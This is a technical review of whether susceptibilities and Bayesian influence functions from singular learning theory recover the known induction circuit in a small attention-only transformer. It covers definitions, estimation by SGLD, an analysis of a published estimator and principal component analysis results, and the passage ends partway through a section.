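# Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions tested against known circuits in language models

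## What is being tested, and what counts as a known circuit?

Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions measure how a trained neural network responds when its training data shift slightly. Both are based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory treats a trained network as one point in a region of parameters that fit the data almost equally well, and both measures are computed over that region. A susceptibility measures how one part of the network, such as an attention head, responds to the shift. A Bayesian influence function measures how a prediction, usually scored by the loss on one test example, responds to a change in the weight of one training example.

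Researchers hope these responses can reveal how a network works inside without anyone having to take it apart piece by piece. Testing this requires a network that people already understand, at least partly, by other means. In small language models, the best-understood circuit is the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that predict repeated text. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) states the central claim that, in an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, a table of susceptibilities couples repeated patterns in the data to the induction circuit in the model. How strongly that would support the method depends on how well the circuit is already understood.

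### Heads, loss and ablation

A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each position. An attention head is a small set of weights that moves information between positions. At each position, the head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives, and the more of that position's content the head adds to the current position's vector. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and heads in the next layer use the vectors that result.

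Training adjusts the parameters $w$ to lower the loss. If $y$ is the token that actually follows the context $x$, the per-token loss is

$$\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w).$$

The loss at a position is 0.69 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of one in a hundred. The model's overall loss, $L(w)$, is the average of these losses over all positions in all contexts.

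Researchers often study what a head does by ablation, which means removing its output and seeing which predictions get worse. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the output from another input. If removing a head sharply raises the loss on a closing bracket, the model probably relied on that head to close brackets. But removing a head can have little effect even when the head matters a good deal, because later layers can counteract the removal of an earlier part. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which applies susceptibilities to the 3-million-parameter model, cites work on this effect, called self-repair.

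### How two heads complete a repeated pair

If a patent has the heading "Prior Art" near the top and the word "Prior" appears again much later, a reader would guess that "Art" comes next. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, a two-layer transformer can make the same guess with two attention heads.

A previous-token head in layer 0 attends from the first "Art" to the token before it, "Prior", and adds information about that token to the vector at "Art". At the second "Prior", an induction head in layer 1 computes a query that matches keys containing this information, and the best match is the first "Art". The induction head copies that token forward, which raises the probability of "Art" as the next token.

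Neither head can do this alone, because one must write the trace before the other can use it. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the two tokens are, so the model can complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B] even for a pair that never appeared in training. The connection between the heads is also visible in the weights. The K-composition score measures how much a later head's keys draw on the directions an earlier head writes to.

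### Many parameters, nearly one function

The weights of a trained network are a single point $w^*$ in a space with one dimension per weight. Many nearby points give nearly the same function, partly because the design is redundant. For example, the query and key weights of an attention head act only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. A weight that matters only for patterns absent from the text can also change without affecting the loss.

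Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information, the matrix that says how quickly predictions change as parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. Neural networks fail this test badly, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a number for how badly at a given trained solution. Take all parameters near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case

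$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (In general a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ also appears as a factor, which does not change $\lambda$.)

If a model has two parameters and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, then $w_2$ has no effect. Within a fixed square around the minimum, the low-loss region is now a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, with area proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Reducing $\epsilon$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. $\lambda$ can be even smaller when both parameters affect the loss. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, Lau and colleagues give $\lambda = 1/4$.

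In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the coefficient $\lambda$ is always $d/2$, whatever the solution. In a network, it varies between solutions and depends on the data distribution. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the allowed error, already small, is halved. A low value means that many nearby parameter settings share the same solution, which is simple in that sense.

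Nobody can measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead work with a probability distribution over nearby parameters, the local posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how heavily a rise in loss counts against a parameter setting, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution stays near the trained weights. A sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from it. The estimate of the learning coefficient is then the average rise in loss over those samples, suitably scaled:

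$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The strip shows why this works. With loss $w_1^2$ and a negligible $\gamma$, the posterior is a bell curve in $w_1$ with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss equals that variance, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives the correct value, one half. The flat direction adds nothing to the loss, however far the samples spread along it.

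Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the coefficient to parts of a network. Their refined version lets only one component's weights vary, measures the loss on a chosen dataset, or does both. They warn that nobody can check the estimated values, because the true coefficient of a transformer is unknown. They still expect the order to hold, so if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true coefficient probably is too.

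### The test model and its heads

The main test object is a network that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. It has two layers with eight attention heads each, about 3 million parameters, and none of the multilayer perceptron blocks that normally follow the attention heads in each layer. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the usual GPT-2 set, so longer words are split into pieces ("wavelength" becomes *wa*, *vel*, *ength*). Training ran for about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes web pages, code, scientific papers and legal opinions. The design follows Olsson and colleagues (2022), who showed that two-layer attention-only transformers can develop an induction circuit. The network is about the smallest language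 model in which one would expect to find such a circuit.

Wang and colleagues then labelled all sixteen heads. The usual notation is layer:head, with both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

| Heads | Label | What established the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Attention scores; ablation agrees |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Attention pattern; function unclear |
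| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Attention scores; ablation agrees |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Multigram | Ablation and manual inspection |
| 1:3, 1:5 | Multigram, bracket-matching | Ablation and manual inspection |
| 0:7 | Multigram, bracket-matching | Ablation, mostly manual inspection |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | Ablation and manual inspection |

The attention scores come from Olsson and colleagues. One measures how strongly a head attends to the token before the current one. The other measures how strongly a head attends, when a token recurs, to the token that followed its first occurrence. Hoogland and colleagues used the first score to identify the two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, and the second to identify the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. They also found that the previous-token heads formed first during training, which is the order the mechanism requires.

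For the ablation evidence, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated each head in turn and, from 100,000 training samples, kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. An automatic procedure then tried to explain each token by one of four patterns, in this order: induction, matching brackets, skip *n*-grams (common sequences with a gap, such as "prevent … from") and plain *n*-grams (common sequences without one). To count as induction, the token had to complete a repeat and the head's strongest attention had to fall in the right place. Each head was labelled with the pattern that explained the largest share of its tokens, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Bracket-matching, skip *n*-gram and *n*-gram heads are together called multigram heads.

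The "largest share" rule is lenient. In the paper's own example, a head with 30% of its tokens explained by brackets and 40% unexplained would still count as a bracket head, so some labels are much better supported than others. Head 1:5 is the clearest bracket-matcher. The procedure explained 98% of its tokens that way, and ablating it sharply raised the loss on artificial sentences with parentheses. Head 1:3 reached 43.2%, mainly through split constructions such as "neither … nor", which Wang and colleagues count as brackets in a wide sense. Head 0:7 reached only 23.4%. Its label relies on manual inspection, which suggested that the procedure had missed many bracket-like cases, and on the finding that removing 0:7 worsens predictions of much the same tokens as removing 1:5.

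The induction heads are better supported, since the attention and ablation evidence agree. Over the course of training, the total loss from ablating 1:7 clearly distinguishes it from its neighbours, but the curve for 1:6 is harder to distinguish from those of the multigram heads.

Head 0:5 is the least certain member of the known induction circuit. Baker and colleagues include it alongside 0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7, citing Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as previous-token heads plus induction heads. They report that 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token, and that its composition with the *multigram* heads of layer 1 rises sharply and then collapses during training. Its role is not yet fully understood, though it appears to help with several *n*-grams and perhaps with brackets. This is weak evidence that 0:5 belongs to an induction circuit, so it is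 better treated as a candidate, with the other four heads as the well-supported part of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues assigned almost all of these labels using attention and ablation, so that they could compare the labels with the refined learning coefficient. They found that heads of the same type mostly had similar coefficient curves over training. Only a finer label on head 1:6, which they describe as an induction head specialised to code, came from the coefficient itself. They got the idea from the refined coefficient measured on code, and then found support for it in the tokens most affected by ablation.

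So the labels were made without using susceptibilities. But George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet are authors of both the paper that mapped the heads and the first paper that tried to recover that map with susceptibilities, so whoever interpreted the new measurements already knew which heads should stand out.

### What a recovery would require

To recover the circuit, a measure must first identify the right heads without being given their labels. It should separate heads 1:6 and 1:7 from the rest of layer 1, and 0:1 and 0:4 from most of layer 0. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight, so a match by chance is unlikely but not negligible, especially if a researcher can look through several patterns in the results. If the measure groups head 0:5 with the induction heads, that could be a discovery about a head nobody understood or a mistake, and we cannot tell which from the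 earlier evidence.

The four heads must also respond to the right pattern in the data. If they stood out together but responded to spaces, for example, the recovery would be poor. Baker and colleagues define an induction pattern as a sequence *uvUuv*, where *u* and *v* are single tokens and *U* is any stretch of text, possibly empty. They require that *v* follow *u* no more than 5% of the time in the Pile as a whole, and they exclude very common tokens such as "the", "to" and the full stop. Without these conditions, any repeated "of the" would count as induction, though the model can predict it from ordinary word frequencies. Unlike the rule in the ablation study, this definition doesn't depend on where any head attends, so the induction tokens are identified independently of the model. The share of induction tokens among the strongest responses must still be compared with their share in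 the text overall, which differs between datasets.

Finally, the result should repeat in networks trained independently. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, and the circuit formed in different heads. In the second model the previous-token head is 0:1 and the induction head is 1:0. In the third they are 0:4 and 1:6. The fourth has two previous-token heads, 0:0 and 0:3, which feed two induction heads, 1:1 and 1:3. The current-token head also changes position, to 0:6 in the second model, 0:2 in the third and 0:6 in the fourth. If a method finds the right heads in all four models, its success cannot be due to a quirk of a head's position. However, Wang and colleagues map the extra models in much less detail. They name only the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and say the rest seem to be multigram heads,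 so these models can test a claim about the induction circuit but not one about bracket-matching.

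## How are susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions defined and estimated?

Suppose a researcher has a language model trained on the Pile and wants to know how it would respond to slightly more computer code. Let $q$ be the distribution of the training data and $q'$ the distribution of the code. Baker and colleagues mix the two in a proportion $h$:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'.$$

At $h=0$ the data are unchanged, and at $h=0.1$ one sample in ten comes from the code. The loss on the mixture, $L^h(w)$, is the same weighted average of the two separate losses. As $h$ rises from zero, it changes at the rate

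$$\Delta L(w) = L_{q'}(w) - L(w),$$

which is how much worse the model does on code than on its usual data when its parameters are $w$.

Adding code also changes the local posterior, because parameters that predict code well become more probable. Take any observable $\phi(w)$, meaning a number one can compute from the parameters, and write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its posterior average when the data follow $q_h$. The susceptibility of $\phi$ is the rate at which this average starts to change:

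$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

The posterior multiplies the loss by $n\beta$, and dividing by it here simplifies the formula that follows.

### Why the response is a covariance

One could sample the posterior twice, with and without the extra code, and compare the averages. For a small $h$ the difference would disappear in the sampling noise. A short calculation makes the second run unnecessary. Let $\pi(w)$ be the part of the posterior that doesn't depend on the data, which here is the penalty on distance from the trained weights. Then

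$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}.$$

Differentiating the exponential at $h=0$ brings down a factor $-n\beta\,\Delta L$. The numerator therefore contributes $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$, and the denominator contributes $+n\beta\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Dividing the sum by $n\beta$ gives

$$\chi = -\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L].$$

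Every average on the right uses the original data. The parameter settings near the trained one already differ in both $\phi$ and $\Delta L$. If settings with high $\phi$ tend to be relatively bad at code, extra code makes them less probable, so the average of $\phi$ falls and $\chi$ is negative.

Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and use a magnet's random fluctuations in the absence of a field to predict how it will respond to one. Elliott and Murfet (2026) point out in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that the identity also has a long history in Bayesian statistics, where Gustafson called the response to a single data point "local case sensitivity".

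The covariance formula describes a posterior average, not what a network does when it is trained further on new data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes this distinction and studies continued training. *Patterning* (2026), which uses susceptibilities to choose training data, assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours. The formula provides no evidence for that assumption, so only retraining experiments can test it.

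### From a dataset and a network to one token and one head

To study a single attention head, Baker and colleagues split the parameters into the head's own weights $v$ and all the others, $u$. Their observable for a component $c$ is

$$\phi_c(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the rise in overall loss when the parameters move away from their trained values. The delta function fixes every weight outside the head at its trained value $u^*$, so the rise comes only from changes to the head.

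Averaging and scaling that rise gives the head's refined learning coefficient, so a susceptibility is close to the rate at which this coefficient changes as the data shift. The two differ because the refined coefficient for the shifted data would measure the shifted loss, whereas $\phi_c$ always measures the original loss.

The data shift can also be narrowed, down to a single token $y$ in a single context $x$. The per-token susceptibility is

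$$\chi^c_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_c,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big].$$

The response to any dataset is the average of these per-token values over that dataset, so one table of per-token values is enough to compute the response to every possible shift. Baker and colleagues checked this relationship in their estimates. They had estimated the dataset susceptibilities with a mixture containing 10% of the new data, so the per-token averages should have been ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958. The two sets of estimates are therefore consistent, although this check could miss an error in the sampling common to both.

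### Bayesian influence functions use another example's loss

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from individual training examples. They give each example $i$ a weight $\rho_i$ in the total loss, normally one, and ask how the posterior average of an observable changes as that weight rises. The same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi) = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial\rho_i}\Big|_{\rho=1} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\ell_i,\phi].$$

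Usually $\phi$ is the loss on another example $j$, so the influence is $-\mathrm{Cov}[\ell_i,\ell_j]$. A negative value means more weight on example $i$ would lower the expected loss on $j$. The influence of an example on itself is minus the variance of its loss, so it is never positive. For a language model, Kreer and colleagues apply the formula to individual tokens, which gives an influence between every token in one set of texts and every token in another.

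Apart from some differences in convention, a Bayesian influence function is thus a susceptibility with a different observable. The per-token susceptibility subtracts the overall loss $L$ because mixing in one token takes weight away from the rest of the data. Raising a single $\rho_i$ leaves the other data weights unchanged, so Kreer and colleagues subtract nothing. They also normally let all the network's parameters vary, since they want to relate data to other data rather than to a particular head.

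Examples with very variable losses can dominate raw covariances, so Kreer and colleagues also divide each covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives a correlation between $-1$ and $1$. When the loss is nearly quadratic around the trained weights, the Bayesian influence function reduces to the classical, gradient-based one.

### A worked covariance and the meaning of its sign

This example uses four draws of one induction head's weights, with every other weight frozen. The invented numbers below show how far the overall loss and the losses on three tokens moved from their values at the trained weights. Token A is the second "Art" in the patent example, a token the head helps to predict.

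| Draw | Overall loss | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Covariance with overall loss | 0.0125 | 0.0325 | 0.0050 | −0.0075 |
| Per-token susceptibility | | −0.0200 | 0.0075 | 0.0200 |

The overall loss rises by 0.25 on average, so the four draws deviate from that mean by −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Token A's loss rises by 0.6 on average, with deviations of −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying each draw's two deviations and averaging the products gives a covariance of 0.0325. We subtract 0.0125, the variance of the overall loss, and reverse the sign to get −0.02.

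If these had been draws of the whole network, the same columns could also be used to calculate Bayesian influences. The influence between A and B would be −0.0125, so giving either token more weight in training would lower the expected loss on the other. The influence between A and C would be 0.02, so giving either more weight would raise the expected loss on the other.

Baker and colleagues say that a head *expresses* a continuation when its standardised susceptibility is negative, and *suppresses* it when the value is positive. To standardise, they subtract the head's average susceptibility over all the sampled tokens, and for plots and principal component analysis they also divide by its standard deviation. The head expresses token A, because changes that damage the head raise the loss on A more than on the average token, as expected if the head helps to predict A. It suppresses token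 C, whose loss falls as the head gets worse, so the head had apparently been making C less likely.

Token B's loss rises when the head gets worse, so the head seems to help with B a little. But B's loss rises less than the average token's, so its susceptibility is positive. A positive value therefore means that the head helps this token less than it helps the average one, and only sometimes that it opposes the token. Baker and colleagues describe the stronger case, in which the token becomes more probable as the overall loss rises. To tell the two cases apart, one needs the covariance before the average is subtracted.

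In the original paper, Baker and colleagues use $\psi$ for the covariance, but their table of signs only makes sense if $\psi$ is *minus* the covariance. Their verbal explanation includes the minus sign, and this report uses the same convention.

### Estimating the averages

The definitions use the true average loss $L$ because it changes smoothly with $h$, while the loss on a fixed sample has no natural way to vary with the distribution. Nobody can compute $L$, which averages over all possible text, so researchers replace it with the loss on samples. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) likewise uses the population posterior for its definitions and the empirical posterior for its estimates.

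Elliott and Murfet justify the replacement in two ways. First, the empirical covariance for an example in the sample is exactly the response to reweighting that example, at any sample size. Second, they cite a proof that the empirical susceptibility approaches the population one as $n\beta$ goes to infinity and $\beta$ goes to zero. Experiments use one fixed value of $n\beta$, so the proof doesn't establish how large the error is in any of them.

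Baker and colleagues set $n\beta = 30$ and the localisation strength $\gamma = 300$. With $n\beta = 30$, a parameter setting whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's is about 5% as likely, before the distance penalty is applied. With $\gamma = 300$, a weight that has no effect on the loss typically varies by about 0.06 on either side of its trained value. With these settings, the data and the penalty limit the spread equally in a direction where the second derivative of the loss is 10, and the penalty dominates in flatter directions.

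To draw from this distribution, SGLD repeats a small update. For a head's weights $v$, with $L_m$ the loss on a random batch of $m$ samples, the update is

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(v_t) + \gamma(v_t - v^*)\Big] + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise with variance $\epsilon$. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back to their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. At the step size Baker and colleagues use, $\epsilon = 0.001$, each update removes 15% of a weight's distance from its trained value and adds noise of about 0.03. Successive draws therefore resemble each other, and 100 draws contain less information than 100 independent ones would.

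They ran four chains for each head, with 200 draws per chain and batches of 64 for the dataset susceptibilities. For the per-token values they used 100 draws and batches of 16. At each draw they recorded the overall loss and the loss on every token in 160 contexts per dataset, about 164,000 tokens. They computed the estimate within each chain and averaged the four results.

Kreer and colleagues instead pool the draws from all chains before computing a covariance. If two chains settle in different places, the pooled covariance includes the difference between them, while averaging the covariances computed within each chain leaves it out. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality the main limitation of their method, because the effect of the sampling settings on the estimates is poorly understood.

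### The published estimator mixes two sets of draws

An ordinary covariance uses the same draws throughout. Baker and colleagues give a formula of that kind in their main text, but the version they implemented, which appears in the appendix, is different. Let $D = \ell_{xy} - L_n$ be the difference between the loss on one token and the loss on a batch of ordinary data. Their per-token estimate is

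$$\hat\chi^c_{xy} = -\,\overline{\phi D}^{\,c} + \bar\phi^{\,c}\;\bar D^{\,\text{all}}.$$

Bars marked $c$ are averages over draws in which only the head's weights move. The bar marked "all" is an average over separate draws in which every weight moves. Adding and subtracting $\bar\phi^{\,c}\bar D^{\,c}$ shows what the formula computes:

$$\hat\chi^c_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_c[\phi, D] \;-\; \bar\phi^{\,c}\big(\bar D^{\,c} - \bar D^{\,\text{all}}\big).$$

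The published estimate is a negated covariance minus an extra term. The extra term is the head's average rise in loss multiplied by the gap between two averages of the same token's loss difference.

The extra term follows from the delta function in the definition of $\phi_c$, so it is not a coding error. The full posterior average of $\phi_c$ is the probability density of all the other weights being exactly at their trained values, multiplied by the average rise in loss when they are at those values. A shift in the data can change both factors, so the derivative has two parts. The covariance comes from the change in the average rise in loss, and the extra term comes from the change in the density.

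The covariance is the natural measure of how the head itself responds, and the extra term can easily obscure it. In the example above, token A's loss rose by 0.35 more than the overall loss when only the head moved. If it rises by 0.55 more when the whole network moves, the extra term is $-0.25 \times (0.35 - 0.55) = 0.05$. This changes the estimate from −0.02 to 0.03, so the head now appears to suppress a token that it clearly helps to predict.

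Standardising doesn't fix this, because the extra term varies from token to token. It does fix a related problem that Elliott and Murfet discuss. The true derivative contains the density as an overall factor, which nobody computes. That factor is the same for every token, so dividing a head's values by their standard deviation removes it exactly, along with any real difference in how strongly the heads respond.

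Part of it also makes the heads look more alike. The average $\bar D^{\,\text{all}}$ doesn't depend on which head we study, so it adds the same pattern over tokens to every head, scaled by that head's average rise in loss. A strong response shared by all the heads could therefore come partly from the whole-model draws. After standardising each head, *Towards Spectroscopy* subtracts each token's average across heads, which should remove most of such a shared pattern. The most direct check would be to recompute the results with the component covariance alone.

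Elliott and Murfet keep the mixed estimator in their 2026 primer and derive it from the delta function. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) keeps Baker and colleagues' general definition but always uses the loss on some dataset as the observable. This avoids the delta function, so one set of draws and an ordinary covariance are enough to estimate the susceptibility. Bayesian influence functions can be estimated the same way.

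### The response matrix

We can learn little about how a model is organised from one susceptibility, so Baker and colleagues collect many in a response matrix $X$, with datasets or tokens as rows and heads as columns. Heads with similar columns respond to the same data, and tokens with similar rows affect the same heads. Comparing the sizes of susceptibilities between datasets is less reliable, because the same $h$ is a bigger change when the new dataset is very unlike the training data.

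Elliott and Murfet illustrate the idea with a simulated magnet whose structure they chose. The magnet is a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. One region fills the left half. A wall divides the right half into top and bottom regions, which can affect each other only through the left region. Elliott and Murfet picked two spins in each region and computed the covariance of each chosen spin with the sum of the spins in each region.

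Every spin had its largest covariance, about 25 to 41, with its own region, while covariances across the wall were between 0 and 1. The upper spin on the left had a covariance of about 15 with the top right region and 3 with the bottom right, and the lower spin on the left showed the reverse pattern. Someone who had never seen the grid could have worked out most of its layout from this table. Such tables can therefore reveal structure when the parts interact strongly and the sampling is good (here, 20,000 samples), but neither condition is guaranteed in a transformer.

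### Patterns in the data as modes

To interpret a response matrix, we also need to know what counts as a pattern in the data. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, represent the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a large array. They then use a standard method, the singular value decomposition, to write the array as a sum of simple patterns, called modes, ordered by strength.

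Take a language with two equally common contexts, "New" and "thank", and two possible next tokens, "York" and "you". "York" follows "New" 90% of the time, and "you" follows "thank" 90% of the time. With contexts as rows and next tokens as columns, the decomposition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix} = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.4\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

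The first piece is the same in every context and makes both tokens equally likely. The second depends on the context, pairing "York" with "New" and "you" with "thank", and is 0.8 times as strong as the first.

A change in the data can be split in the same way. If a new dataset strengthens both phrases from 90% to 95%, the change is 0.05 times the context pattern. If it strengthens only "New York" by the same amount, the change is 0.025 times the context pattern plus 0.025 times a pattern in which "York" becomes more likely and "you" less likely in every context.

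Now imagine two heads. The first responds only to the context pattern, with a susceptibility of −4, and the second only to the general preference for "York", with a susceptibility of −2. The response matrix is then

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-0.2 & 0\\ -0.1 & -0.05\end{pmatrix}}_{X} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.05\\ 0.025 & 0.025\end{pmatrix}}_{A}\ \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0 & -2\\ -4 & 0\end{pmatrix}}_{P}.$$

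The rows of $X$ are the two datasets and the columns are the two heads. $A$ contains the amount of each pattern that each dataset adds. Its first column is for the general preference for "York" and its second is for the context pattern. $P$ describes how each head responds to each pattern. Baker and colleagues show that susceptibilities factor in this way whenever the data shift changes which tokens follow each context but not how common each context is.

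Researchers can estimate only $X$, from which they hope to learn about $A$ and $P$. In structural inference, Baker and colleagues attempt this by applying principal component analysis to the response matrix. Each component pairs a pattern over tokens with a pattern over heads. But many choices of $A$ and $P$ give the same $X$, and principal component analysis picks one whose patterns are at right angles to each other, which the patterns of real circuits need not be. Baker and colleagues therefore expect to recover at best combinations of modes, or a coarse version of them. Moving from web text to code also changes the contexts themselves, so for real datasets the factorisation motivates the method more than it proves that the method works.

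The estimates may also miss rare patterns. Chen and Murfet argue that, under certain assumptions, estimates of the learning coefficient are insensitive to sufficiently weak modes, and that the inverse temperature determines how fine a pattern the estimates can resolve. They prove this only for the learning coefficient, but susceptibility estimates rely on the same sampling, so a blank in the response matrix is weak evidence that the model does not use a pattern.

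### What the computation costs

Each head needs its own draws, and at each draw the researcher must measure the loss on every probe dataset. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as

$$mC(T + kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of draws (around 100), $T$ the cost of one training step, $k$ the number of probe datasets and $F$ the cost of running the model forward once. With 16 heads, 100 draws and 13 datasets, and a forward pass at a third of the cost of a training step, this comes to about 8,500 training steps, roughly a sixth of the small transformer's whole training run.

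The runs took a lot of compute for such a small model. The dataset susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints took ten A100 GPUs about 20 hours each. The per-token values, computed only for the final checkpoint, took 16 GPUs 50 hours each, split across four independently trained models. Baker and colleagues also ran the method on all 384 attention heads in each of two larger public models. One checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

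Bayesian influence functions avoid the factor $m$ because they use the same set of whole-model draws for every pair of examples. At each draw, Kreer and colleagues run the model forward on all $n$ training examples and $q$ query examples, so the time grows with the product of the number of draws, $n + q$, and the number of parameters. They need to store only the losses to compute all $n \times q$ influences, including those between individual tokens.

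## Do susceptibilities recover the induction circuit in a small language model?

Baker and colleagues looked for the induction circuit by building two response matrices for the 3-million-parameter transformer, one for each layer. Each row is a token in its context, and each column is one of the layer's eight heads. They drew the tokens at random, 20,000 from each dataset.

They standardised the columns and applied principal component analysis to each matrix, which finds the pattern of responses that accounts for most of the variation between tokens, then the pattern that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. Each component has a coefficient for every token and a loading for every head. Multiplying a token's coefficient by a head's loading gives the amount the component adds to that head's response to that token.

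The calculation uses no labels for heads or tokens. If the same component separates the circuit's heads from the other heads and gives induction tokens extreme coefficients, the analysis has connected the circuit with the pattern that the circuit predicts.

### What the components contain

To interpret a component, Baker and colleagues took the tokens with the largest coefficients and counted how many of them followed each of six patterns:

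- **Word start:** a space followed by letters.
- **Word part:** a token made only of letters that does not end a word.
- **Word end:** letters followed in the text by a space, a delimiter or a formatting token.
- **Induction pattern:** the second token of a rare pair that has already occurred in the context.
- **Spacing:** spaces, line breaks, tabs and similar characters.
- **Right delimiter:** a closing bracket, alone or joined to other punctuation, as in ");".

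A token can follow more than one pattern. Induction patterns occur at 10% to 20% of tokens, depending on the dataset, so a 15% share among a component's top tokens would not show that the component responds to induction in particular.

| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit |
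| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Brackets |
| Other five together | 2.10% | 0.36% | |

All the heads in a layer have similar loadings on the first component. Baker and colleagues interpret this component as word segmentation, the division of text into words. Individual susceptibilities fit this interpretation. In the patent dataset, the token with the highest positive susceptibility was *ength*, the last piece of "wavelength", for all sixteen heads, including both induction heads. In code from GitHub, spaces made up 45% of the total negative susceptibility of head 0:0 and 41% of that of head 0:1.

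We can work out how similar the heads are. With eight standardised columns and equal loadings, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + 7r}{8},$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between two heads. The reported shares give $r \approx 0.95$ in layer 0 and $r \approx 0.99$ in layer 1. Anyone who knows how one layer 1 head responds to a token can predict the other seven responses almost exactly.

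The induction circuit appears in the second component. In layer 1, the loadings of heads 1:6 and 1:7 have the opposite sign to those of the other six heads. In layer 0, the loadings of the two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and the current-token head (0:5) have the opposite sign to those of the other five. The component also distinguishes induction patterns in the data.

Some split of this kind was inevitable, because the components are orthogonal. If the first has equal loadings, the loadings of the second must sum to zero. The split is therefore informative only in which heads fall on each side.

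### Expression relative to the other heads

If the layer 1 split were perfectly even within each group, the loadings would be about 0.61 for each induction head and −0.20 for each of the other six heads. For a token with a coefficient of −1, the component would then contribute −0.61 to the susceptibility of each induction head and 0.20 to that of each other head. A negative susceptibility counts as expression, so in this component the induction heads express the token and the multigram heads suppress it.

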